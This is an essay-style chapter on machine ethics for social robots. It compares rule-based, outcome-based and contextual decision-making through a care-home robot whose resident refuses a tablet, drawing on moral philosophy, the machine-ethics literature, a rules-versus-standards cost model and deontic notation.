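# How robots should choose between rules, outcomes and context in social settings

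## Rules, outcomes and context as ways for a robot to decide

A social robot works among people and interacts with them as part of its job. Social robots carry trays in hospitals, greet visitors in lobbies and remind people in care homes about meals and medicine. This work is subject to norms, the shared standards of what one must, may or must not do in a given kind of situation. For example, one should not interrupt, pass on what a patient said in private, or keep pressing someone who has said no. People pick these standards up over years and mostly apply them without noticing. A robot's designers have to decide in what form it will get them.

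A robot can choose its actions by three broad methods. With a rule-based method, the robot chooses an action because that action conforms to rules stated in advance. With an outcome-based method, it predicts the results of the available actions and compares them. With contextual judgement, the hardest of the three to define, it recognises which features of the particular situation matter, and how.

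### The refused tablet

A robot in a care home brings a resident one of her regular pills, and she refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, remind her later or tell a nurse.

Suppose a resident refuses a tablet. A robot with rules to respect a resident's refusal and to report every missed dose would leave her alone and tell the nurse. But if she has also asked it to keep the refusal private, and a third rule protects her privacy, the rules conflict. An outcome-based robot would estimate how much harm a missed dose would do, whether she would take the tablet in an hour, how much a second reminder would annoy her, and what the nurse would have to leave undone to see to her. Putting numbers on all of this is a substantial task. A robot with contextual judgement would start from why she refused, because the right response depends on the reason. Her daughter may have given her the tablet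 at lunch, or she may feel sick, have lost track of the day, or be tired of a machine telling her what to do.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to put ethics into software, describes a very similar case, handled by a medical adviser that Anderson and colleagues built in 2006. When a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save her life, the program treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous, since she may not foresee the consequences, and advises the nurse to try again. The nurse can ignore the advice. Nobody tested the program with real users, so it is evidence only that such reasoning can be programmed. Its design also illustrates how easily rules, outcomes and context mix. The program followed rules it had derived from training cases, and its advice here depended on what would happen without the drug and how well the patient understood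 that. If she had refused a vitamin pill instead, there would be much less reason to try again.

### The ethical views behind the methods

Each method resembles older theories in moral philosophy. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) describes deontologists as judging an act by whether it conforms to a set of rules, regardless of its consequences. The rules may come from a social contract, from religion or, as Immanuel Kant thought, from reason alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) picks out two of the several versions Kant gave of his basic test. The first requires people to act only on a policy that they could at the same time will as a law for everyone. The second requires them to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. In the case of the tablet, someone who treats the resident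 as a container for the right dose fails the second version, on Kant's view, even if the dose does her good.

Consequentialists hold that right and wrong depend only on consequences. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) distinguishes the two main branches of this view. For the usual, maximising act consequentialist, an act is permissible only if no alternative would produce better consequences. For a rule consequentialist, it is permissible if the rules with the best consequences permit it. An act consequentialist would therefore consider this particular refusal, this evening, while a rule consequentialist would ask which general rule about refusals would work out best. Neither has to value only health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists freedom among the things that some consequentialists value for their own sake. On such a view,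 overruling the resident is itself a bad result, to be weighed against the benefit of the medicine.

W. D. Ross thought in 1930 that there were several basic duties and no master principle above them. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a weightier duty in the situation overrides it. For example, a carer has a duty to respect a resident's choice and a duty to keep her from harm, and both apply when she refuses her medication. Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about which duty is weightier.

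Virtue ethics, which goes back to Plato, Aristotle and Confucius, starts from character. Its defenders hold that good acts exemplify virtues such as kindness or honesty and bad acts exemplify vices, and that it takes practical wisdom to see what a virtue requires in a particular situation. The question about the tablet becomes what a kind and honest carer would do, which rules out tricking her into swallowing it.

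The particularists go furthest. Jonathan Dancy, their leading figure, argues that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles at all. He bases this mainly on holism, the claim that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with colour. The fact that a thing looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that the resident also refused yesterday is a reason to fetch the nurse if she has been growing confused, but a reason to stop bothering her if she has thought it over and made up her mind. Ross would disagree about how far this goes, since he thinks a broken promise always counts against an act, however much else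 speaks for it. Holism is only the claim that reasons can vary in this way. Some features may still count the same way every time, so a designer who finds Dancy persuasive can still include a rule that the robot must never force a tablet into anyone's mouth.

### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

What makes an act right is a separate question from what procedure an agent should use to choose. Deontology therefore need not be paired with rules, consequentialism with prediction, or virtue ethics and particularism with context. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that critics who attack act utilitarianism (the best-known form of act consequentialism) for being impractical confuse the two questions. In a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not calculate forces while planning a shot.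 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, did not expect anyone to go through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement.

Hooker gives four kinds of reason why a consequentialist wouldn't want people to decide by calculating outcomes. First, people often don't know what all their options are, what might result from them, how good or bad the results would be, or how likely. Second, finding out takes time and effort that may outweigh the benefit. Someone who walks to work for months while researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy loses more than the difference between the bicycles could be worth. Third, people miscalculate and bias their estimates in their own favour. Fourth, people need to be able to rely on each other, and nobody could relax around neighbours who would break a promise whenever they had convinced themselves that breaking it was for the best.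 Hooker concludes that virtually all consequentialists would have people live mostly by familiar rules against such things as stealing, lying and promise-breaking.

Hooker is writing about human beings, and the reasons do not all apply to robots with the same force. A robot calculates quickly and has no interests of its own to favour, though it can be set up to favour other people's. A care home that is short of staff may well have it give a lot of weight to saving nurses' time. Ignorance is still as much of a problem, since a robot at the bedside probably knows less about the resident than the nurse does. The need for assurance seems to me the strongest of the four reasons, and if anything stronger with robots than between people. A resident cannot be very sure that the robot will respect her refusals if she learns that it overrides them whenever it calculates that doing so would have better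 results.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, used the distinction to divide moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, described in *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978), people act on fairly simple, general principles instilled by their upbringing. Without these principles, they would be like a driver who had to work out afresh at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. At the critical level, they consider the case in full detail and look for a judgement they could accept whichever person's place they occupied. Hare argues that this leads to the same verdicts as act utilitarianism. A being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, whom he calls the archangel, would need only critical thinking. At the other extreme, the "prole" (Orwell's word) is incapable of critical thinking and has to get his principles from other people.

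In Hare's terms, a robot that runs on fixed rules is a prole, and its designers have to do the critical thinking for it. If they follow Hare, they look for the set of rules whose adoption brings the robot's actions closest to what the archangel would do. A designer can therefore be a consequentialist and still build a robot that never predicts a consequence. Hare also explains how to test a rule. Suppose seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5 per cent. A case in which a belt traps a driver in a burning car is then not a good reason to go without one. Similarly, a single case in which telling the nurse went badly does not refute a rule of telling the nurse. Designers need to know how often such cases occur and how bad they are.

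This approach is weakest when two intuitive principles conflict, because Hare says intuition cannot settle the matter and critical thinking has to. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would have to think critically very often. I think care homes support this objection, since when a resident's refusal of medicine matters, respecting the resident almost always conflicts with protecting them from harm. Either the designers settle that conflict beforehand, or the robot does some critical thinking itself, or it hands the decision to a person. Hare declined to say when one should switch from intuitive to critical thinking, because the answer depends on the thinker's abilities. For a robot, that makes it an engineering question, and some engineers have built both levels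 into one machine.

### Machines with ethics in them

Machines vary greatly in how much of this thinking they do themselves. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorts them into four groups. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, as when a cash machine checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, works out what to do, and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has features such as consciousness and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example.

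A locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time is an implicit agent. The care-home robot becomes an explicit agent when it has to weigh the resident's refusal against her health. The choice between rules, outcomes and context mainly concerns explicit agents, and how the robot should handle the refused tablet doesn't depend on whether a robot could be a full agent. Moor also considers explicit agents the proper target, because they are sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

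Moor also cautions that a robot's ability to choose well does not show that the choice should be the robot's. This matters more to the resident than any of the definitions do. A robot might be perfectly competent to decide what someone should eat at her next meal, but she would probably still prefer, justifiably, to decide for herself.

### What a designer has to supply

Bench-Capon compares deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics by what it takes to build each into an agent. He deliberately requires only that the agents behave in a way that would count as ethical in a person, while their designers do the ethical thinking. His test case is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, which he draws as a state transition diagram, a chart of the situations the agents can be in and the actions that lead from one to the next.

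Deontology is the easiest approach to build. The designer writes the rules and deletes the forbidden actions from the chart, so the agent cannot break a rule. By Moor's classification, this looks like an implicit agent, whatever the philosophy behind it. But the designer has to foresee every situation and every exception. A robot of this type cannot set a rule aside when it should, as when a driver must cross onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a pedestrian.

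The designer of a consequentialist agent supplies a function that scores outcomes and a procedure that searches through them, much as in a chess program. The agent also needs a complete and reliable model of the possible situations and where each action leads, which is available in chess but rarely in everyday life. Bench-Capon suggests that if a grasshopper asking for food has a gun, an ant whose model doesn't include the gun will refuse and be killed. Similarly, a care-home robot's model may leave out the possibility that a resident's husband has been giving her tablets from his own supply.

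Bench-Capon found few if any working agents based on virtue ethics, so he proposes a design. The designer ranks the values, and the agent builds arguments for and against each action and uses the ranking to decide between them. Other parties can contribute arguments, so a nurse could tell the robot that the doctor stopped the drug this morning. The agent can also defend its choice in terms that people recognise, which an agent that only cites its rules can hardly do. But it must judge whom to believe and which risks to take, and Bench-Capon concedes that this extra reasoning may not be very reliable.

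Bench-Capon concludes that deontology suits small, well-defined problems, consequentialism suits larger ones that are still well defined, and virtue ethics becomes necessary where the designer cannot adequately foresee what will happen. The first two conclusions seem sound. The third rests on a proposal worked through on a fable, and its ordering of values needs more care than the fable reveals. Purely as an illustration, he borrows Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which bodily needs come before independence and self-respect. A care-home robot that applied this hierarchy literally would always put a resident's health above her refusal, which few people would call virtuous. Nallur, surveying the field a year later, found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain. He suggests working out an ethics for one domain at a time as a possible stepping stone. For this robot, that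 would mean starting from what carers owe to a resident who refuses.

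## Choosing roles that a robot can fill

Someone has to decide whether a robot will be a resident's carer before anyone can work out what it owes her when she refuses her medicine. A role is a defined job with its own tasks, duties, permissions and people served. In a care home, the robot could carry a locked box of medicines from the pharmacy to the nurse and never encounter a refusal. It could take the medicine to the resident and refer every refusal to the nurse. Or it could decide for itself how to respond to each refusal. The same machine might do the driving and carrying in all three roles, but only the third requires a way to weigh the resident's choice against her health.

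Whom the robot serves matters as much as which tasks it does. If it works for the nurse, a resident who asks it to keep her refusal private is asking the wrong party, and the robot should tell her so. If it works for the resident, as a paid companion would, reporting her begins to look like a breach of confidence. Much of the conflict between privacy and reporting goes away once the home has decided whom the robot works for.

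### Moral competence for one job

In 2016, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study how people and robots interact, argued against the moral Turing test, which a machine passes if people who question it about morality cannot tell it from a human being. They considered the possible objection that robots will have particular jobs before they are general actors in society, so a robot's moral competence need only cover its own job. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, quotes the passage without mentioning that it describes an objection to their view. Arnold and Scheutz wanted designers to verify how a machine reasons instead of checking how well it imitates people. Designers can do that for a single job too, so the objection is compatible with their proposal.

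The premise is hard to dispute, since hospitals and care homes buy robots for particular jobs. A robot receptionist has to know which visitors may go upstairs and what it may tell them about a patient, but it doesn't need a view on whether a promise to a dying friend is binding. The conclusion needs more care, because a job limits what the robot sets out to do but not what happens around it.

### Stable settings

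Some jobs also suit machines better than others. In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He calls this the stable-world principle. Chess is as stable as a situation can be because its rules don't change, but influenza is much less stable. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from search queries, missed the swine flu of 2009 because that outbreak came out of season. Google's engineers revised the program, but it then overestimated flu in later winters. Gigerenzer and his colleagues got better results by simply assuming that the latest figure for flu-related doctor visits would stay the same.

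The flu case is stronger evidence against elaborate prediction than against rules, because a very simple rule performed best. Language models have since become good at many tasks that are neither well defined nor stable, so the principle no longer identifies what machines cannot do. It is more reliable for comparing settings. Any robot a care home buys will probably make fewer mistakes in the more stable of two jobs.

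A robot that learns may also fail to notice that its setting has changed. Delacroix describes this problem in Bayesian learning, where a program updates its confidence in a model of the world as data comes in. With common methods, each observation reduces the program's uncertainty, however surprising the observation is. After a long quiet period, the program has almost no uncertainty left, so new data hardly changes its model. Engineers can counter this by permanently keeping a little uncertainty in the model, or by making the program look for unusual cases. Suppose the care-home robot has learned over a year that a resident who refuses her tablet at eight will take it at nine. Then she has a small stroke, and her refusals start to mean something else. Without these safeguards, the robot may keep coming back at nine, while a nurse would probably notice that the resident's speech had changed.

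### Fitting the setting to the machine

A designer who cannot find a stable setting can sometimes make one. In industrial robotics, the envelope is the space that a robot can reach, and factories arrange the work inside it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "enveloping" for adapting an environment to what a machine can do. His favourite example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which hot water and a rotating arm are enough to clean the plates, instead of a robot that washes them at a sink as people do.

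Scott Robbins, who writes on the ethics of AI, developed the idea in 2020 under the name "envelopment". He argued that people can safely use a machine whose reasoning they do not understand, provided they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. All five matter in practice for the tablet robot. If its makers trained its speech recognition on healthy adults, it may not recognise a "no" from someone with slurred speech after a stroke, and the home needs to know that before letting the robot take refusals.

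A care home could do a lot of enveloping. The pharmacy could seal each dose in a barcoded packet, the lift could take calls from the robot, and staff could keep one side of the corridor clear. These changes would make the robot's job more like chess, with little inconvenience to anyone. But unlike a dishwasher's envelope, a care home's has people living in it. The home could also have everyone take their tablets in their rooms at eight o'clock, so that the robot wouldn't have to search the garden and the day room. Floridi warned that people may end up adapting to their machines. Anyone who proposes changing a care home to suit a robot should have to show that the residents lose nothing by it.

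### When a rule is worth its cost

Even in a stable setting, writing a rule may take more work than it saves. Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist at Harvard, analysed this problem in law in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves much of that decision to a court, which determines afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to investigate the question in advance, but standards take more work to use because drivers and courts have to work out the answer each time. Rules are therefore the better choice when similar cases come up often.

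A robot's designers can likewise settle a question in advance or leave it for a nurse to decide on the day. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| | Rule | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | £20,000 | £2,000 |
| Handling one case | £0.10 | £2.00 |
| Chance of an error costing £50 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected cost of errors, per case | £0.50 | £0.10 |
| Total per case | £0.60 | £2.10 |

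The rule costs £18,000 more to write and check, and then saves £1.50 a case, so it pays for itself after 12,000 cases. More generally, let F be the cost of setting up, c the cost of handling a case, p the chance of an error and L the loss from one. The rule breaks even after

(F_rule − F_judgement) ÷ [(c_judgement + p_judgement × L) − (c_rule + p_rule × L)]

cases, as long as the amount in square brackets is positive.

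A rule that breaks even after 12,000 cases does so in 120 days if it covers a robot's deliveries and the robot makes 100 a day. If the residents of the same home refuse a tablet twice a day in total, a rule about refusals takes more than sixteen years to break even. A company with fifty such homes would break even in 120 days, but only if one rule fits the refusals in all of them. The calculation should therefore count only similar cases. Kaplow makes this point about accidents, which are common as a class although the circumstances of each may be rare.

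The result also depends on the setting. Suppose the home starts taking residents with dementia, and the rule's error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Each case now costs £1.60, and the rule needs 36,000 cases to break even. At 4 per cent, the rule costs as much per case as the nurse, so it never recovers the £18,000. Above 4 per cent, it costs more per case than the nurse.

More serious errors have the same effect. With the original error rates, the rule's advantage disappears once an error costs £237.50. At £500 an error, the rule costs £5.10 a case and the nurse £3.00. A rule that is accurate enough to deliver newspapers may therefore be too inaccurate to deliver medicine, even if it makes errors no more often.

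The model counts one £5,000 error the same as a hundred £50 errors, even if the £5,000 error is a fall that a resident never recovers from. It also adds everyone's costs together, although the care home keeps the savings in nurses' time and residents are harmed by most of the errors. A manager who looks only at the total could therefore approve a rule that no resident would accept.

### The case against giving robots moral decisions

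Some writers would keep robots out of certain jobs altogether. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2020) reviewed machines whose makers had described them as ethical. Winfield and colleagues built a robot that predicted where other robots, standing in for people, were heading and blocked their way if they were about to enter a "hole". When two headed for the hole at once, it sometimes dithered between them. A successor to the Andersons' medical adviser, running on a small humanoid robot, decided whether to remind a patient to take her medicine and whether to report her to an overseer if she did not. This is nearly the same problem as the refused tablet. Sharkey found that each system worked only in a narrow domain and would be better described in plainer terms, the Andersons' as a patient reminder and Winfield's as a safety system.

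Sharkey argues that a job needs a morally competent decision-maker when it involves situations that are ambiguous, depend on social context and have no single correct answer. Paying out the right amount from a cash machine or landing a plane smoothly on autopilot doesn't involve such situations. But a carer has to decide which of an old person's activities to help with and which to prevent, a teacher when to praise a child, and even a bartender who has had enough. One response is to keep trying to build ethical robots, but Sharkey thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of these jobs. She also rejects building such robots and finding their limits by testing, since nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny for long periods to find out whether it harms them.

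Sharkey's evidence about what robots can do is dated. When her article first appeared in 2017, she could still say that nobody had achieved robust understanding of ordinary language, but a robot running on a current language model can discuss a refusal fluently. Her argument about responsibility holds up better. The people who build and deploy a robot remain responsible for what it does, and calling the robot ethical makes it easier for them to forget this.

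Her criterion also works better for single decisions than for whole jobs. A robot can pour drinks while a human bartender decides whom to serve. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish between a machine being in a morally charged situation and people giving it a moral role there. A therapy dog in a care home is surrounded by illness and grief, and its trainers make sure that it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, looks for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but Corti gives its result to the operator, who decides what to do and so keeps the moral role.

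Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go through the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents, machines that reason about morality without direct human input. One is that complex machines are unpredictable and so need moral competence to govern themselves. They reply that people can restrict where such machines operate. Nobody could predict AlphaGo's moves, but this did no harm because the program could only play the board game Go. Another reason is that a moral machine could refuse to let people misuse it. But if an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, it is unclear whether fetching it would be misuse or good service. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the question.

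These replies show that the usual reasons are weak, but not that a robot with some moral reasoning would do worse than one without it in the same job. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mostly leave that question to their opponents. Before buying a robot that can weigh a refusal, a care home should ask whether one that passes refusals to the nurse would be enough.

### Emergencies in simple jobs

Restricting robots to simple jobs doesn't keep them out of morally difficult situations. Scheutz argued in another 2016 paper that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, so that whatever the robot does or fails to do may harm someone. For example, a robot carrying linen down a corridor might find a resident on the floor, and driving round her would be terrible even though helping her isn't part of its job.

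Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that if every machine that could harm someone needs moral reasoning, then so do factory robots and, once harm includes the misuse of personal data, televisions and kettles. This is a good objection to the claim that potential for harm is enough, but it is weaker against the corridor robot, which, unlike a kettle, can respond in several ways. It can stop, go round, call for help or fetch someone. Its designers have to choose among these, because a robot with no instructions about people on the floor will treat them as obstacles.

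People can decide in advance what a care-home robot should do when it finds someone on the floor. The robot stops at a distance, calls the nurse and stays until somebody comes. Detecting a person on the floor is a hard perception problem, but the robot does not have to weigh possible responses. A person who sits down to tie a shoelace will cause a false alarm, but the home can tolerate a few of those.

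Stopping is not always safe either. A robot that stops in a doorway during a fire, or in front of staff running to a cardiac arrest, makes the emergency worse. Designers therefore need to walk the actual corridors and look for places where a stationary robot would be in the way, though they will still miss some. Even so, a corridor robot that meets an emergency once a year and hands it to a nurse within seconds faces far fewer such decisions than a robot whose ordinary work consists of them. Jobs differ greatly in how many moral decisions they involve and in how many of those a designer can settle beforehand, although Scheutz is right that no job is free of them.

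### Tasks and posts

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that when a robot takes over part of a nurse's work, it does not also take over part of her position. He distinguishes organisations, in which people coordinate their actions for a shared end, from institutions, whose shared end is a collective good such as health care or security. Institutional roles come with rights and duties that derive partly from that good, and many of these are moral. A police officer's right to arrest an offender is an example.

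Miller thinks robots can fill simple organisational roles. Two robots could lift a piano on to a truck, each adjusting to what the other does. If they did such work regularly, in somewhat varied circumstances, they might hold the job of moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. Their programmers would have given them their aim, and the robots would not have intentions in the human sense. Miller therefore calls what they do a "joint doing" instead of a joint action.

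He gives several reasons why robots cannot hold institutional roles. People can control a robot but cannot have authority over it. A nurse given an instruction by a matron can recognise a duty to follow it or, in a bad case, a duty to refuse, but a robot can recognise neither. A robot also cannot answer for its conduct by justifying it to someone with the authority to ask. And many institutional roles call for discretionary moral judgement, where the rules conflict or don't cover the case, and the same case may never come up again in the same form.

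An engineer might try to get round the last problem with proxies, meaning physical features that a robot can detect and that usually go with the moral ones. In Miller's military example, a robot that cannot recognise innocence could be ordered not to fire at anyone without a weapon or a certain uniform. That may work against a regular army, whose soldiers wear uniforms because the law of war requires it, but it fails with spies and terrorists, who take care to look like everyone else. In a care home, the proxy for a refusal that staff should respect might be a clear "no" from a resident with no diagnosis of dementia. A resident confused by an unnoticed infection would pass this test, while one with mild dementia who knows exactly what she doesn't want would fail it. Even though nobody in the home is disguising anything, the correlation is too loose to decide the matter by itself.

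Miller restricts his claims to existing robots. He assumes that they have no consciousness and care about nothing, and readers who doubt this have less reason to accept that robots cannot recognise a duty. The point about accountability needs much weaker assumptions. However well a robot chose, it would make no sense to call it before a disciplinary hearing or strike it off the nursing register. If it gives a resident the wrong tablet, the people who designed, own and operate it can answer for the mistake. So when a robot takes over one of a nurse's tasks, somebody must still hold the duty that went with it, and the home should be able to name that person before the robot starts.

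### A role whose costs remain in dispute

People broadly agree on what counts as an error in a delivery job, such as taking linen to the wrong floor or bringing lunch cold, but they don't agree on what counts as an error in companionship. For *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) screened 1,518 publications and analysed 248. They looked at robots whose main purpose is social, such as Pepper, a talking humanoid that some care homes have used as a storyteller and fitness instructor. They found at least 60 broad ethical aspects in this literature, affecting the people in care, those who provide it, and society and the health system.

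Most of the topics they discuss involve both possible benefits and possible harms. A robot may reduce loneliness, but it may also give relatives and staff a reason to visit less. It may make a resident less dependent on other people but more dependent on a machine that breaks down. Collecting health data threatens residents' privacy, yet some might prefer a robot to a human carer in the bathroom because it has no personal interest in what it sees. Care may improve because staff are less tired, or get worse because the home gives the robot work it cannot do. The outcome often depends on the home's circumstances. During a pandemic lockdown, for instance, the alternative to a robot's company may be no company. Deception is more likely to do harm than good, especially when a robot looks like a person or an animal and the resident has dementia.

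Leineweber and colleagues set out to describe the debate, without grading the quality of the publications or weighing the arguments. Their count of 60 considerations therefore doesn't measure how dangerous companion robots are, and may partly reflect how many ethicists have written about the subject. The review does establish that nobody can yet fill in Kaplow's comparison for this role with any confidence. The loss from a delivery robot's error is hard to estimate, but for a companion robot people disagree about whether some items in the comparison are losses at all, and the home and the resident may well give different answers.

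### Judging a role

A care home or designer can judge a proposed role by listing the decisions it involves and asking the same four questions about each.

How often similar cases come up determines whether a rule is worth writing. Cases from other homes should count only if they really are similar.

One way to find out how much the cases vary is to describe thirty recent ones to two experienced nurses and ask each what she would do. If they agree, a rule could probably use the facts in the descriptions. If they keep asking for more information, or agree only when they can see the patient, the decision depends on things the robot may not be able to detect.

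Whether a robot should fill a role depends partly on how serious its errors would be and whether they can be undone. A late newspaper is a minor error with no lasting effect. An error that could kill or permanently injure someone should not be averaged with other errors, and the home should leave decisions that risk such an error to a person unless it has very strong evidence that the robot makes the error less often.

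The choice of role should also depend on who can step in and how soon. A nurse at the end of the corridor is a safeguard, but she may not be one at three in the morning, when she is alone with sixty residents. She also needs to keep practising moral judgment. Delacroix worries that people who leave moral questions to machines will lose the ability to think about them, and a nurse who sees only the refusals that the robot reports to her has fewer chances to notice when it is wrong.

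For the care-home robot, the answers might look like this.

| Decision | Similar cases | Variation | Worst likely error | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which way to take the medicine box to the nurse | Many a day | Low | Delay, or a collision at low speed | Any member of staff |
| Whether the person in the chair is the one the tablet is for | Many a day | Low, if residents wear wristbands | Someone takes the wrong drug, perhaps irreversibly | The nurse, if she checks before the resident swallows |
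| Whether to accept a refusal | A few a day | High | A missed dose that matters, or pressure on someone entitled to refuse | The nurse, if the robot tells her in time |
| Whether to start a conversation with a lonely resident | Many a day | High | Disputed | Staff and family, if they notice |

Choosing a route is suitable for a robot. Identifying the resident is a frequent and fairly uniform task, so by Kaplow's test alone it is an excellent candidate for a rule, but the possible harm is serious enough to justify a second check by a person or a separate device. Accepting a refusal is poorly suited to a robot by almost every criterion, though the robot can still bring the tablet, record exactly what the resident said and call the nurse. Conversation is harder to classify, but a home might reasonably try it with residents who want it and can easily send the robot away. Whether the public would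 want robots in these jobs is a separate question, as is whether the residents would.

The answers can change from one shift to the next. If the nurse who handles refusals is off sick and nobody replaces her, the robot is in practice deciding about refusals again, even though no one gave it that job.

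## Writing rules for a social robot

Suppose the robot only has to bring the tablet and, if the resident refuses it, record what she said and call the nurse. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a refusal, how soon the robot must call, and whether it may offer the tablet again in the meantime. The people writing these rules first have to find out which norms the home already follows. They then state each norm as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, and define when it applies in terms of things the robot can detect.

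### Asking people for their norms

Most norms apply only in particular kinds of places. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz, Vasanth Sarathy and colleagues showed people pictures of everyday places, such as a library, and asked what one may, should or must not do there. The answers depended heavily on the place, so the researchers' formal model attaches a context to every norm. The model also includes a measure of how well the evidence supports each norm. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) applies the idea of context-specific norms to the humanoid robot Pepper. The robot initially knows which actions it can perform but not which are acceptable. In each new scene, it asks a human partner which are obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and stores the answers for that context.

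Asking people about actions one at a time works well for norms, because people follow many that they would never think to list. But the robot learns only the norms of whoever answers. A nurse might permit it to enter a resident's bathroom to check for a fall, and the resident might not. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) raised the related question of whether it should matter who bought the robot (the patient, a hospital or a worried relative). A home that wants norms about refusals should at least ask residents separately from staff.

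Vanderelst and Willems instead surveyed 223 people in the United States about a case almost identical to that of the refused tablet, publishing the results in 2020. In their scenarios, a patient called Annie will not take her medicine as prescribed and will develop one of eight non-fatal conditions as a result, ranging from very mild to severe. Respondents marked which of twelve robot actions they would permit. Six of the actions intruded on her privacy, such as informing her doctor, and six on her autonomy, up to physically restraining her.

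For about half of the combinations of action and condition, more than 75 per cent of respondents gave the same answer. Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from these answers. The robot should always ask again and should never restrain anyone. It should always take some action when the refusal would bring on acute schizophrenia. If the condition is severe, it should record the decision and inform the doctor or someone the patient trusts. If the condition is less severe, it should never restrict the patient's autonomy. Respondents disagreed about small intrusions on privacy when the condition was mild, and about restricting autonomy when it was severe. They also ranked the actions by how much each intruded on autonomy and on privacy. Agreement on these rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.64 for autonomy but only 0.37 for privacy.

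When they launched the survey, Vanderelst and Willems wrote that broad agreement would suggest a robot with agreed ethical behaviour might be possible, while wide disagreement might mean users would have to tune each robot substantially. The result fell between the two, which suggests using a few fixed rules for everyone and adjusting the robot for each resident on matters such as who is told about a missed vitamin. The respondents were online workers with a median age of 34, and few worked in health care. Their answers are an easy source of candidate rules, but a care home can put the same questions to the people who will live with the robot.

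### Three rules in notation

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, gives rule writers a compact way to state what they have collected. Three rules for the refused tablet might look like this:

1. When a resident refuses a tablet, the robot must not make her take it: F(force / refuse).
2. When a resident refuses a tablet, the robot must tell the nurse within five minutes: O(tell / refuse).
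3. When at least half an hour has passed since the refusal and the robot has not offered the tablet again, it may offer it once more: P(offer / refuse ∧ wait ∧ ¬offered).

F stands for forbidden, O for obligatory and P for permitted. The action comes before the slash, which means "given that", and the conditions come after it. ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each of the three letters can be defined using either of the others. An action is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, so F(A / C) is the same as O(¬A / C). An action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it, so P(A / C) is the same as ¬O(¬A / C).

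Rewriting a rule in this form shows what its author left out. The reporting rule covers every tablet, including vitamins, although the survey found no agreement that a robot may report a refusal with minor consequences. A pharmacist could list the important medicines, and the rule would become O(tell / refuse ∧ listed). The notation also makes some contradictions easy to find. If the resident has asked for privacy and the home adds F(tell / refuse ∧ private), a program can detect that the robot cannot satisfy both rules, but the home needs another way to choose between them.

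*What am I allowed to do here?* uses a model developed by Sarathy and colleagues, which gives each norm two numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the home asks ten people whether the robot must report a refusal. Seven say yes, one says no and two don't know. The lower number is 0.7, the share of the evidence that supports the norm, and the upper number is 0.9, the share that does not contradict it. If everyone had an opinion and the home were evenly split, both numbers would be close to 0.5. If hardly anyone had an opinion, they would be close to 0 and 1. A single percentage would hide this difference, which matters because the home should discuss the norm if people disagree but gather more opinions if few people have one.

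Each word inside the brackets then needs a test that the robot can carry out. Saying "no" or pushing the cup away is a refusal, but someone has to decide whether a resident is refusing if she says nothing for thirty seconds or says she will take the tablet after her programme. The condition also needs an end point. If "refuse" stays true all evening, the robot will report a resident who changed her mind and took the tablet a minute later. The deadline is just as important, because without it the robot could put off telling the nurse forever without breaking the rule.

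With these definitions, the rules are simple to apply, and nearly all the difficulty is in recognising a refusal. The planner, the software that turns a goal and observations into a sequence of actions, checks which conditions currently hold. It then removes the forbidden actions, adds the obligatory ones to its task list with their deadlines, and chooses freely among the rest.

### Rules in ordinary language

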